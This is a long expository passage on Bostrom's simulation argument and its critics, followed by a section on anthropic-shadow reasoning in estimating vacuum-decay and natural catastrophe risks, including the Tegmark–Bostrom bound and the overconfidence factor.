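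Bostrom insists that the bland principle is much weaker than the premise of the doomsday argument, which treats you as a random pick from all humans even though you know when you live. The bland principle applies only while you have no information about which group you belong to. If a window popped up in front of you with a message that you were in a simulation (Bostrom's example of how the simulators might reveal themselves), the principle would no longer apply. The bland principle is a special case of SSA, but a person can accept it and reject SSA.

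It also does not address which world is actual, and a change between the draft and the published paper shows why this matters. In place of f_p, Bostrom's 2001 draft used the probability that humanity avoids extinction before the posthuman stage, and treated it as equal to the fraction of civilisations that do so. Suppose you think it equally likely that all civilisations survive and run N simulations each, or that none survives. Putting a survival probability of 1/2 into the draft's formula gives a credence in SIM of N / (N + 2), which is practically 1 when N is a million. This is exactly SIA's answer. With the published principle, you are almost certainly simulated in the first case and certainly not in the second, so your credence is about 1/2, which leaves room for serious doubt about the simulation hypothesis.

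### How it differs from Descartes's demon

Descartes imagined a demon that deceives him about everything outside his own mind, and modern philosophers imagine a scientist who keeps a brain in a vat and feeds it false sensations. Both stories raise the question of how we can know that the world is as it appears. Bostrom (2005) points out in *Why Make a Matrix?* that they give no positive reason to believe in the demon or the vat. Even if a few brains in vats existed somewhere, they might be so rare compared with brains in skulls that you could reasonably give negligible credence to being one.

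The simulation argument assumes that ordinary science is reliable. It uses what we know about computers from physics and engineering to estimate how many simulations an advanced civilisation could run, and concludes that we must change our minds about something. That need not be our belief in the external world. Someone could instead lower her estimate of humanity's chances of reaching a posthuman stage, or decide that posthumans will not be interested in running such simulations. In the FAQ, Bostrom says the result should make us more confident of one disjunction, a claim of the form "this or this or this", rather than less sure of things in general.

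### What each claim would mean for humanity

If almost no civilisation becomes posthuman, then humanity almost certainly won't either, because we have no reason to think we are specially protected. Evidence about our own case could override this estimate. For instance, if astronomers found a giant asteroid on course for Earth, we should rate our chances lower than the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman. Bostrom thinks the most natural explanation for such widespread failure would be that civilisations tend to develop some powerful and dangerous technology, such as self-replicating molecular machines that feed on organic matter.

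Humanity might stay near its present level for a very long time before going extinct. Bostrom also allows that technological civilisation might collapse and leave primitive societies on Earth indefinitely. In that case f_p could be close to zero without humanity going extinct, so the formula supports a broader claim than the paper's abstract, which refers to extinction before the posthuman stage.

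If civilisations survive but run almost no ancestor-simulations, their development must converge strongly. Even if most posthumans disapproved of simulations, they would still need laws that reliably stopped every wealthy individual who wanted to run them, or else practically all such individuals would have to lose the desire. Bostrom suggests they might lose it because posthumans may know too much to learn anything from replaying their past, and may find it more efficient to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres than to amuse themselves with simulations. He is less convinced that they would abstain on moral grounds, because it is not clear that creating a human race is wrong, even one that suffers. For anyone worried about extinction, this is the most comfortable of the three possibilities, but it implies that our descendants will be very unlike us, with no rich and independent people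 who have ordinary human desires and the freedom to act on them.

If we are simulated, what we see is a small part of what exists, and the physics of the simulators' world may differ from ours. The simulators may be simulated too. Bostrom thinks the possibility that we are simulated should change daily life very little, because we know almost nothing about the simulators' motives, and ordinary observation remains the best guide to how they have set up our world. He mentions some possibilities that science would otherwise seem to exclude, such as an afterlife in another simulation, or rewards and punishments for how we behave. Even people who are not simulated could not be sure of that, so they too would have a selfish reason to behave well.

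He also considers simulations of a single mind, in which everyone else is an unconscious imitation. An ancestor-simulation contains about 100 billion minds, so most simulated people would live in single-mind simulations only if these were about 100 billion times as common as ancestor-simulations.

Bostrom says that we may hope to be in a simulation, since that would make it less probable that nearly all civilisations fail. But a simulated civilisation that became posthuman might start running its own simulations, and the computer at the bottom level would have to run all of them. The simulators might therefore shut us down just before we reached that stage. If so, he says, our best hope is that posthumans aren't interested in running simulations.

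Because the three claims are linked, evidence about one changes the credence we should give the others. If we learned of a hazard that destroys practically every advanced civilisation, early failure would become more probable and the simulation hypothesis less so. If we came close to technological maturity with no such danger in sight, the simulation hypothesis would become more probable. The strongest evidence for it would be that we were about to switch on ancestor-simulations ourselves, because that would count heavily against both early failure and lack of interest. In Bostrom's view, we would then have to conclude that we are almost certainly simulated. He restates this in the paper's last sentence, writing that unless we are in a simulation now, our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor-simulation.

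### The credences Bostrom has stated

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom recommends dividing credence roughly evenly among the three claims. This suggests a credence of about a third in the simulation hypothesis, although the claims can overlap. For example, posthuman civilisations could be very rare and still run so many simulations that most people like us live in them.

His later figures are lower. In 2005 he called a degree of belief of "something like 20%" quite reasonable, and in 2007 he told The New York Times that his gut feeling, "and it's nothing more than that", was a 20% chance. He did not explain in either place why he had lowered his estimate from a third to a fifth, and neither number follows from the formula, which gives no way to estimate f_p or f_I. In *The Simulation Argument*, his annotated list of the debate, he says that we lack grounds for eliminating any of the three propositions.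 By 2025 he would say only that he gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability", since giving a number might suggest more precision than he has.

Bostrom thinks some people have more reason than others to believe they are simulated. If simulators are mostly interested in famous or powerful figures, they might run many partial simulations in which only those figures are conscious. A disproportionate share of conscious lives would then belong to prominent people, so a prominent person has a little extra evidence of being simulated. Bostrom calls this reasoning murky. In a 2026 interview that Felton reports, he gave Musk and Donald Trump as extreme cases, but he did not think the effect was large compared with the reason everyone has.

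## Objections and replies to the simulation argument

Bostrom's argument has two stages. He first argues that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisation becomes posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisation runs ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. Philosophers often call this the trilemma. He then uses the bland indifference principle to argue that, if the third claim is true, you should be nearly certain that you are simulated. A critic can accept the trilemma and reject the second stage. Other critics argue only that we are not in a simulation, which is compatible with both stages because the first or second claim may be true instead of the third.

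### Possibilities the trilemma leaves out

The three claims cover every possibility only if simulated people would be conscious and posthumans would have enough computing power to run them. The philosopher David Chalmers makes these premises explicit in his book *Reality+* (2022). He calls anything that would stop simulated people like us from greatly outnumbering unsimulated ones a "sim blocker", and concludes that either there is a sim blocker or we are probably simulated. Early extinction and lack of interest are sim blockers, and so are the impossibility of conscious simulations and a shortage of computing power. Chalmers's version is safer than Bostrom's, because any new obstacle a critic thinks of counts as another sim blocker. It is also less informative, since it would not be very surprising if something kept simulated people rare. According to Godfrey-Smith (2023), Chalmers gives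 scenarios of this kind a probability of about 25%.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith asks what sort of hardware a simulated mind would need. The parts of a computer that simulates a brain do not interact in the way neurons do. Computers also simulate galaxies, and it is not obvious why simulating a brain in particular should make a machine conscious. If minds needed special hardware, posthumans might still build it, so this objection defeats the simulation argument only if nothing they could build would support a mind, or if the hardware would require so many resources that they could make very few simulated people.

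Barry Dainton argued in 2002 that we may well be living simulated lives even if computers cannot sustain consciousness, as Bostrom notes in his list of contributions to the debate. A simulated environment could instead be fed to a living brain. But the simulation argument depends on large numbers of simulated lives, and living brains are probably harder to mass-produce than programs.

Anthony Brueckner (2008) objected to the idea of simulations inside simulations, without disputing substrate-independence. He read Bostrom as relying on simulated people to run ancestor-simulations of their own. He argued that a simulated person only seems to build a computer, just as a brain in a vat cannot really build another brain in a vat, so no further minds would come into existence.

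Bostrom's 2009 reply contrasts simulations within simulations with dreams. Someone who dreams of writing a program has written nothing, but a program that runs inside another program does run. A small Java program can imitate a whole computer, which then runs a second Java program, and the electrons in the same physical machine carry out every step of both. Likewise, if a simulated person switches on a simulated computer, the physical machine does something it would not otherwise have done. Bostrom thinks it would be odd to hold that brains and computer emulations of brains can be conscious but that emulations of those emulations can't. Anyone who accepts substrate-independence should probably agree.

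The trilemma does not depend on nested simulations. Bostrom had written only that simulated civilisations "may" run their own simulations, but Brueckner quoted him as writing "will". In his reply, Bostrom also doubts that nesting would increase the total number of simulated people, because the machine at the bottom has to supply all the computing power, and its owners might run fewer simulations if each one needed more of it. He adds that he thinks we are probably not simulated, which fits the 20% probability of being simulated that he had given elsewhere.

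### Claims that physics rules simulation out

In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued that the physical limits on computing make it nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Bostrom cites him as one of the critics who assume that a simulation would have to be complete, rather than just detailed enough to convince its inhabitants. Video games already draw only what the player can see, and some generate new landscape as the player reaches it. The simulators could also read every neuron in a simulated brain, and so prepare a scene just before the person turned to look. Even if complete simulations were possible, Bostrom thinks we would be unlikely to live in one, because the same computing power could run a vastly greater number of simplified ones.

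In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, the astronomer Kipping (2020) gives another reason why physics cannot refute the simulation hypothesis. If we are simulated, the laws we have discovered belong to the simulation and may not apply to the computer that runs it.

The trilemma could fail if ordinary physics is accurate and even simplified ancestor-simulations that need little computing power are infeasible. Civilisations could then survive, become very advanced and want to run simulations, yet run none. Whether the trilemma fails in this scenario depends on how "posthuman" is defined. Bostrom's 2003 definition requires most of the technology that we can already show to be physically possible, so all three claims could be false together. He later counted powerful simulation technology as part of being posthuman. In this scenario, that would make the first claim true automatically,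 but the claim would then imply nothing about the danger of extinction.

Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and co-authors make the stronger claim, in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), that the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible. They divide the complete theory of physics into a part that an algorithm can compute and a further layer that no algorithm can. This layer contains truths that cannot be formally proved, like the true but unprovable statements of mathematical logic. A computer could at best reproduce the first part. Since they think our universe depends on both, they conclude that it is not a simulation.

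A comment published that December, *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), replies that this confuses what we can prove about a universe with what the universe has to compute. To rule out a simulation, one would have to show that nature solves an uncomputable problem to get from one moment to the next, and there is no evidence that any physical process does so. John Conway's Game of Life illustrates the difference. Cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, which any laptop can apply. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out, but a laptop can compute the next step without answering that question.

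This reply seems right. Even if the universe as a whole contained something uncomputable, ancestor-simulations would not have to reproduce it, so the trilemma would survive. It would fail if human brains relied on uncomputable processes, because then no computer could run a mind like ours. A fact about the ultimate theory of physics would not be enough to show that brains rely on such processes.

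Other physicists have looked for traces that a simulation would leave. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2014) supposed that simulators would compute physics on a grid of points, as human physicists do when they model quarks. The grid could make the highest-energy cosmic rays arrive unevenly from different directions. John Barrow suggested in 2007 that we might see glitches or small drifts in the constants of nature. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect advanced civilisations, includes similar ideas, such as rounding errors in the laws of physics and quantum effects that serve to save resources. The review cites David Wolpert (2024) on the possibility that the simulators are our own future selves. It presents Bostrom as concluding that simulated minds vastly outnumber biological ones, and so omits his first two claims.

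Bostrom does not expect such tests to find anything. Human physicists already use improved grids that remove the distortion these tests look for, and covering the observable universe with a uniform grid would be a very wasteful way to deceive a few billion people. He applies the same reasoning to a 2017 result by Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin on how hard it is for classical computers to simulate certain quantum systems. Some newspapers reported the result as proof that we are not simulated, but simulators could use quantum computers or fake the readings. If simulators can fake anything, though, finding no traces of a simulation is very little evidence that we are not in one, and this kind of test can detect only crude simulations.

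### Civilisations of unequal size

The clearest error in the original paper is mathematical, and Bostrom himself reported it with the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011). The formula for the simulated fraction uses one average, H, for the number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. But an ancestor-simulation replays only the history of the civilisation that runs it. If the civilisations that run simulations had unusually small early populations, their simulations would be small too, and H would not cancel out of the formula.

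Suppose that one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman and runs a million simulations of its history, which contains 100 billion people. If the other 999 civilisations also contain 100 billion people each, about 99.9% of all people are simulated. Now suppose that the other 999 contain 100 trillion people each. The simulations still contain 10^17 people, but the real histories now also contain about 10^17, so only about half of all people are simulated.

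In general, let q be the share of civilisations that run simulations, M the number of simulations each of them runs, and r the number of times larger the other civilisations are. Then:

f_sim = qM / (qM + q + (1 − q)r)

The three terms at the bottom stand for the simulated people, the real people in the civilisations that run simulations, and everybody else. With q at one in a thousand, the formula gives these results:

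| Size of the other civilisations | Simulated share, a million simulations each | Simulated share, a trillion simulations each |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| A thousand times larger | 50% | 99.9999% |
| A million times larger | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The first repair is to assume that the difference in size is not astronomically large. Bostrom and Kulczycki show how to recover the trilemma if civilisations that run few or no simulations are, on average, at most a million times larger than those that run many. This limit is generous. If the civilisations that run many simulations have about 100 billion people in their early stages, the others would need an average of more than 100 million billion to exceed it. A population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years to reach that total, and a species would probably have died out or become posthuman long before then.

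But the table shows that the limit works only if M is much larger than a million. With a trillion simulations each, the simulated share is at most 99% only if, for every civilisation that runs that many, about 10,000 do not. If at least 99 of those 10,000 are posthuman, no more than 1% of posthuman civilisations run simulations on that scale. If fewer than 99 are, about 99% of all civilisations never become posthuman. One of Bostrom's three claims therefore holds, if 99% counts as "almost all".

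The second repair uses what we know about our own place in history, and doesn't limit the size of civilisations. It ranks everyone by how close their birth was to the making of the first processor that ran at one megahertz, about forty years before the paper appeared. If your rank is one billion, exactly one person in each history has your rank, provided that somebody there builds such a processor and at least a billion people are born before the posthuman stage. This holds however many people live in that history altogether. In the worked case, even if all the civilisations reach the computer age, there are a million simulated people of your rank for every thousand real ones, which restores the 99.9%.

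This reasoning works as long as nothing else you know about yourself shows that you are not simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki imagine a case in which we have reason to think that simulators always shut down any simulated civilisation that fails to develop ancestor-simulations within a few years of building its first processor. We built ours decades ago and have not developed ancestor-simulations, so our continued existence would be evidence that we are not simulated.

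They also mention a third repair, using the doomsday argument against the hypothesis that some civilisations have enormous populations, but they prefer not to depend on it. Wehr (2017) tried to state the two main repairs in formal logic and claims to have found serious errors in both. His draft corrects the errors, but he thinks the results are much less impressive than the originals, partly because vague words for size made the originals sound stronger. The calculation above supports his complaint about vague words, since "a significant number" of simulations has to mean something like a trillion there, and "extremely small" means 1%.

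### Whether the simulated share should fix your credence

The philosopher Brian Weatherson accepts every step of the simulation argument except the last. He thinks we will probably survive, stay interested in simulations and find enough computing power, so he believes that simulated people will come to outnumber unsimulated people, which is more than Bostrom believes. But he denies that this should make you think you are simulated.

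Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, looks for a general rule behind the bland indifference principle. The rule can't be that your credence in having any property should equal the share of people who have it, because you may know both that few people like spaghetti westerns and that you do. The obvious fix is to apply the rule only to properties you don't know whether you have, but Weatherson shows that this leads to a contradiction.

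Suppose that last night you stubbed your toe in a rocking chair while you watched baseball, listened to bootleg recordings of the Go-Betweens and thought about the simulation argument. Almost nobody else has had an evening like that. A "suman" is a human who has had such an evening or a simulated person who hasn't. If more than 90% of people are simulated, then more than 85% are sumans, because very few simulated people have had such an evening. You don't know whether you are simulated, so you don't know whether you are a suman. Under the rule, you should be more than 90% confident that you are simulated and more than 85% confident that you are a suman. But a simulated suman has not had such an evening, so you must be at least 75% confident that yours never happened, although you remember it well.

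Weatherson sees no purely formal way to exclude "suman" and keep "human". One might exclude "suman" because you know how you spent the evening, which is relevant to whether you are one. Weatherson replies that you know the same thing about being simulated, since if you are simulated, you are a simulated person who had that evening. Nor does it help to call "suman" artificial because its definition mentions the evening. One could just as well define "human" in terms of "suman" and the evening.

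On the most promising reading, the rule governs your credences before you consider any evidence. The simulated share then settles your present credence only if none of your evidence bears on whether you are simulated. Weatherson gives several reasons to doubt that. Some philosophers hold that evidence includes the objects one perceives, so someone who sees a dagger has different evidence from a simulated person who seems to see one, even if neither can tell. Others count the stimulation of one's eyes as evidence, and a simulated person has no eyes. Lacking a reason to think that the evidence favours one side also doesn't give you a reason to think that it favours neither. He concludes that you are allowed, but not required, to be confident that you are human.

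Bostrom replied in 2005 that Weatherson misreads the principle, has no sound argument against the correct reading, and does not address Bostrom's arguments for it. They do agree that the principle applies to credences before you update on evidence. It was never meant to cover properties such as being a suman, because your memories are plainly evidence about whether you have them.

The remaining disagreement is about what counts as evidence. If nearly everyone is simulated, and everyone reasons "I can see my hands, so I am human", then nearly everyone is wrong. Bostrom would take this as a reason not to trust the inference. Weatherson can answer that the simulated people never had the evidence, because they saw no hands, so their mistake gives a human no reason to doubt her own conclusion. But this is an odd kind of evidence if people who lack it would claim to have it as confidently as people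 who do have it.

A more popular objection is that the simulations may not exist yet, so we could be the original people whose descendants will build them. This took up much of a long conversation on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2019. Bostrom agrees that this is possible, but the argument is about how probable it is. If most people with experiences like ours will turn out to be simulated, and all of them guess that they belong to the original generation, most of them will be wrong. The objection is not a reason to think that we are among the few who would be right.

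Crawford (2013) argues that, on some cosmological theories, the same kind of counting leads to the much worse conclusion that we are brains produced by random fluctuations, and takes this to show that the reasoning is faulty. On these theories, the universe lasts long enough after the last planets have decayed for fluctuations to produce more brains like ours than any number of simulations could. Bostrom would reject the cosmological theories instead, and says that cosmologists now mostly do the same. This is consistent with his 2002 discussion of freak observers, where he argued that a theory should make our observations typical. But a sceptic may then ask why implying that most people like us are simulated should not count against a theory in the same way. One possible answer is that a random brain's memories have no connection with the world, so a theory that implies we are random brains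 undermines its own evidence. Whether this is also true of a theory that implies we are simulated is a separate dispute.

### Whether the argument undermines itself

Bostrom estimates the power of future computers from the physics we observe, but if we are simulated, we may know nothing about the physics of the world where the computers are. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, gives the most careful version of this objection. According to Birch, the trilemma requires good evidence about the physical limits of computing, while the indifference principle requires that you have no good evidence for any fact that would settle whether you are simulated, such as the fact that you have two real human hands. But surely you know at least as much about your hands as about the limits of computing, and if so, the two requirements conflict.

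Bostrom replies that at least one of the three claims holds whether or not we are simulated. If we are not, our evidence about computing is sound and the trilemma follows from it. If we are, the real world evidently permits simulations and the third claim is true.

Birch replies that the second half of this does not follow. The third claim is that *nearly everyone* with our kind of experiences is simulated, and one simulated person does not establish that. For all we could tell from inside a simulation, simulating a single mind might take a computer the size of a galaxy. This leaves four possibilities: one of the original three claims is true, or we are simulated.

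He then adapts Bostrom's junk DNA example to show that this weaker result does not determine anyone's credence. Suppose you hear that 60% of people carry a certain sequence, but also that only non-carriers reliably get the true figure. If you are a carrier, the real share could be anything. The figure therefore does not justify a credence of 60% or more that you are a carrier, because you can trust it only if you are not one. In the same way, you can trust the conclusion that most people are simulated only if you are not simulated yourself.

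Birch also considers whether a simulated person could at least find a lower limit on the real computer's power, since it must be at least as powerful as any computer it simulates. But the simulators could make one person believe in powerful computers without simulating them, using almost no computing power.

He accepts that a person might not know who she is and still know physics. If she knew that a simulated duplicate shared all her experiences, she could not tell which of the two she was, but their beliefs about the world would be equally well founded. He doubts that posthumans would make such exact duplicates. She could also keep her knowledge of physics if simulated people generally saw the true physical laws, but he sees no reason to expect that either.

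People in an ancestor-simulation would have accurate evidence about computing, because a replay of the simulators' own past has to include what their scientists found out about physics and computers. In a world where posthumans run millions of such replays, nearly everybody with your evidence about computing is simulated, and the evidence is accurate for all of them. The step that Birch attacks then looks sound. His objection is much stronger against simulations of invented worlds, where the laws could be anything, and we have no way to know which kind of simulation we would be in. The objection shows that Bostrom needs an assumption about the simulators' aims as well as about their computers.

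The physicist Sean Carroll (2016) pointed to a different tension, between the argument's assumption that worlds like ours can run ancestor-simulations and its implication that ours probably can't. If simulated civilisations run their own simulations, each level has less computing power than the one above, until the lowest can't simulate anyone. In Kipping's model of this, a civilisation runs λ simulations, and a share p of simulated civilisations run their own. When there are many levels, the share of all realities that lie on the lowest one is 1 − 1/(pλ). If λ is 10,000 and p is one in ten, that is 99.9%, so we should expect to live on the lowest level.

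Kipping thinks people on the lowest level could still build simulations detailed enough to suggest that conscious ones were possible, and would then arrive at Bostrom's trilemma. Bostrom accepts that most civilisations may be simulated ones that never run simulations. But this too makes our apparent prospects in computing a poor guide to what we will achieve, which gives Birch some support.

### How probable each claim was to begin with

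The trilemma does not determine how to divide credence among the three claims. Kipping's main aim is to correct people such as Musk, who tacitly rule out the first two claims. Kipping combines those two into one hypothesis, that nobody ever simulates conscious beings, and gives it a prior probability of 1/2. The other half goes to the hypothesis that somebody does. If that hypothesis is true and there are N simulated realities, the chance of being in one is N / (N + 1). The fact that you exist in some reality is certain on both hypotheses, so it changes nothing, and:

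P(simulated) = 1/2 × N / (N + 1)

This stays below 50% however large N becomes. Kipping then takes into account that we have not yet run any such simulations. The probability of this is 1 if nobody ever runs them, and (λ − 1)/λ if somebody does and there are many levels. With ten simulations per civilisation (λ = 10), the odds that anyone runs simulations become 9 to 10. If anyone does, we must be simulated, because the original civilisation runs simulations and we do not. The probability that we are simulated is therefore 9/19, about 47%, and it rises towards 50% as λ increases.

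Kipping's limit of 50% comes from his prior. Someone who gave each of Bostrom's three claims a prior of one third would end with a probability of about one third that we are simulated, and neither way of dividing up the possibilities is obviously better. His result doesn't affect the trilemma, but it depends on rejecting SIA. Someone who accepts SIA would weight the second hypothesis by its N + 1 realities, assuming that all realities have equal populations, and get a probability of N / (N + 2), which is close to certainty when N is large.

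Kipping agrees with Bostrom that if we began to run ancestor-simulations, we should think it very probable that we are simulated. In Kipping's model, the probability depends on how often simulated civilisations manage to run simulations of their own. If λ is 1,000 and one in ten simulated civilisations runs simulations, then at least 100 simulated civilisations do so for each unsimulated one, and if we succeeded too, we should be about 99% confident that we are simulated. But Bostrom also suggests that simulators may step in to stop simulated civilisations from using too much computing power. If they always did, only the original civilisation would ever succeed, so running simulations would show that we are not simulated, even though preparing to run them could be evidence that we are.

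In *Simulation expectation*, the philosopher Thomas argues that he is much more likely to be a simulated person than an unsimulated one. Bostrom avoids this bold conclusion, and Thomas notes that it is not what the simulation argument claims. Thomas compares only simulated people with unsimulated people, so he can leave aside whether he is a random brain. He also assumes that if he is not simulated, his experiences are generally accurate. Thomas and Kipping can therefore both accept the trilemma and still disagree about whether the probability of being simulated is above or below one half.

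Critics can also look for evidence that one of the first two claims is true. Like Bostrom, the philosopher Preston Greene warned in 2020 that simulators might shut us down if we ran ancestor-simulations. He added that testing whether we are simulated might have the same result, because finding out could spoil the purpose of the simulation. Bostrom agrees that it would be wiser not to run a decisive test, if one existed. Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* uses Greene's warning to argue for the second claim. Every civilisation has to consider that it may be simulated, so each has a reason not to run ancestor-simulations, and Harris infers that they don't. Bostrom replies that this reason would have to deter nearly all civilisations, including any dissenters inside them. If just one civilisation in ten thousand went ahead and ran a million simulations, and civilisations were of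 similar size, 99% of people would be simulated.

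## Estimating catastrophes from a record that only survivors can read, 2005 to 2010

Observation selection effects also had a more practical use at FHI: estimating the risk of natural disasters. The usual method is to count how often a disaster has happened before. But if a disaster would have left no one alive to record it, the absence of past cases may be very little evidence that the risk is low. Bostrom took up this problem in FHI's first year, in a debate about whether physicists could accidentally destroy the world.

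### The safety of particle accelerators

Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance could create a small bubble of the lower state, which would grow at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Physicists call this vacuum decay. In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a particle accelerator could trigger it, and answered by pointing to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that collide at energies far above those of any accelerator. Hut writes in *Vacuum Stability* that many collisions between two of the most energetic cosmic rays have taken place in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which a signal could have reached us by now. None of them set off vacuum decay, so weaker collisions in a laboratory shouldn't either.

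Jaffe, Busza and two other physicists repeated the argument in 2000 for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York. They reported in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that about 10^47 comparable collisions have occurred in our past light cone. They expected the collider to produce about 2 × 10^11 in its lifetime, so they put the probability that it would cause vacuum decay at no more than 2 × 10^−36.

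They also considered strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert any ordinary matter they touched. Their evidence was that the Moon's surface has undergone about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei without turning into strange matter. This gives a much weaker limit, about one chance in 100,000 according to *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, and even that assumes that these collisions are a good model for the collider's collisions between gold nuclei. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, later summarised Hut and Rees's own argument as an inference from the survival of the Earth and the Moon. Hut's account doesn't mention the Moon, but both versions rely on the survival of something we depend on or live close to.

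Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, the long version of a short paper in *Nature*, object that our long survival gives a false sense of security. Suppose that vacuum decay typically sterilised a region like ours every 10,000 years. We could then expect to last only about another 10,000 years. But any observers left would be in regions that had escaped so far, so they would still look back on billions of years without a disaster. Our own long survival is therefore not evidence that such disasters are rare.

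This example works only if the universe is enormous. At one event every 10,000 years, the chance that a region lasts 4.6 billion years, the age of the Earth, is about one in 10^200,000. The visible universe has only about 10^22 stars. Unless the whole universe is vastly larger than the visible part, the hypothesis implies that there would probably be no observers, so our existence does count against it.

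### A bound from the Earth's late formation

Tegmark and Bostrom look for evidence that would have been different if such catastrophes were common. For most of the feared disasters, they use objects whose destruction would not have harmed us. If a black hole or a strangelet had consumed Mercury or Neptune, astronomers would still detect the planet's mass by its pull on the other planets, so we know that this has not happened in 4.6 billion years. A loophole remains, because a collapsing planet might spray out particles that would destroy the Earth too. To narrow it, they point to the many stars more than ten billion years old and to planets around other stars, which cannot have imploded because astronomers have seen them pass in front of their stars.

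None of this helps with vacuum decay. The bubble would travel at the speed of light, so we could not see it destroy anything before it reached us. For this case they use the date the Earth formed.

Let τ be the average time between sterilising events in a region of space. The probability that the region escapes for a time t is e^(−t/τ). Suppose a planet forms at time t_p after the Big Bang and observers evolve on it after a further time t_o. The region has to escape for the whole of that time, which has probability:

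e^(−(t_p + t_o)/τ) = e^(−t_p/τ) × e^(−t_o/τ)

If evolution takes about as long on late planets as on early ones, the second factor is the same for both and cancels when we compare them. It therefore doesn't matter that nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve. With f(t_p) for the rate at which habitable planets form, the formation dates that observers find for their own planets are distributed in proportion to:

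f(t_p) × e^(−t_p/τ)

The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were one billion years, a planet that formed when Earth did would be about 1/55 as likely to end up with observers as one that formed four billion years earlier. If τ were ten billion years, it would be about two thirds as likely. If vacuum decay were frequent, nearly all observers would therefore live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late.

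This calculation treats us as a random pick from all observers, as SSA does. It rules out values of τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, below 1.6 billion at 99%, and below 1.1 billion at 99.9%. Tegmark and Bostrom state the last result as an upper bound of about one sterilising event per billion years. The 99.9% means that if τ were 1.1 billion years, only one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. The probability that the bound is correct is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely each value of τ was beforehand.

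In a sceptical article for Nature News, *Are you confident about that?*, Ball (2005) mistook the upper bound for an estimate and told readers that a habitable planet is sterilised every 1.1 billion years "with 99.9% probability". Ball also compared the method to the doomsday argument, because both seemed to draw conclusions about unknown events from the mere fact that we exist. The comparison isn't quite fair, because although the method shares SSA with the doomsday argument, it also uses the Earth's date of formation and a model of when other planets formed.

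Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson published the model in 2004 in *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life*. They simulated the build-up of the heavy elements that planets need, along with the supernovae and gamma-ray bursts that might sterilise them. *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way* (2015) estimates that about 77% of the stars that might harbour complex life are older than the Sun, by an average of about 3.1 billion years, compared with about one billion in the 2004 model. The earlier figure is lower partly because the 2004 model made habitable planets less likely around old stars, which contain fewer heavy elements. If habitable planets are older than Tegmark and Bostrom assumed, their bound becomes stricter, because the Earth's late formation would be even harder to reconcile with frequent catastrophes.

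Tegmark and Bostrom thought uncertainty about planet formation could change their result by about 20%, and variations in the catastrophe rate across time or place might change it by about 10%. A correction from the astronomer Jordi Miralda-Escudé would strengthen the bound. A bubble of lower vacuum can reach a given place from anywhere in its past light cone, and the volume of that region has grown as the fourth power of time for much of the universe's history. The chance of escaping would then be e^(−(t/τ)^4), which falls much more steeply for planets that form late.

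The physicist Adrian Kent raised a more serious objection in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005). He called it a fundamental error to suppose that frequent catastrophes would make almost all civilisations arise much earlier than ours. The inference fails if catastrophes strike planets one at a time. Nothing can destroy a planet before it exists, so a planet that forms late has the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years as one that forms early, and its formation date is no evidence of how often catastrophes occur. But vacuum decay destroys whole regions, including places where planets have not yet formed. In the extended version of their paper, dated 18 December 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom rely on late formation only for vacuum decay, and thank Kent among those who found loopholes in the first version. Kent withdrew his note the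 same day.

Tegmark and Bostrom then return to accelerators. According to the Brookhaven review, nature would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as the collider would. If nature does so at most once in a billion years, the collider's risk is at most 10^−12 a year. They also conclude that a natural catastrophe is "highly unlikely" to wipe out life on Earth within the next billion years. That goes too far, because if τ were 2.5 billion years, a value they can exclude only at 95% confidence, the chance of a catastrophe within a billion years would be about a third. The bound is reassuring over a century or a million years. It doesn't cover nuclear war, engineered diseases or any natural disaster that leaves a planet habitable.

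### The overconfidence factor

Disasters can distort the record without sterilising the planet. The 2010 paper, published in *Risk Analysis*, extends the reasoning to disasters that humanity might survive, such as large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. Bostrom notes in *Papers related to the Anthropic Principle* that the journal's editors gave it their award for the best paper of the year.

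The simplest case has one possible catastrophe in some stretch of the past. Let P be the probability that it happens and Q the probability that humans survive it if it does. If it doesn't happen, the model assumes that we are certain to be here. By Bayes's rule, the probability that it happened, given that we exist, is:

P(catastrophe | we exist) = (P × Q) / ((1 − P) × 1 + P × Q) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

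Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom use the example of an eruption on the scale of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra. Suppose such an eruption has an even chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one, so P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Of a thousand planets like ours, 500 have no eruption, and people survive on all of them. The other 500 have an eruption, and people survive on only 50. People are therefore alive to study the record on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or one in eleven, had an eruption.

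The overconfidence factor η (the Greek letter eta) is the true probability divided by the probability given survival:

η = P / (PQ / (1 − P + PQ)) = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

In the example, this factor is 0.5 divided by 1/11, or 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the actual probability of the eruption is 5.5 times our initial estimate. The next table gives the factor for other values.

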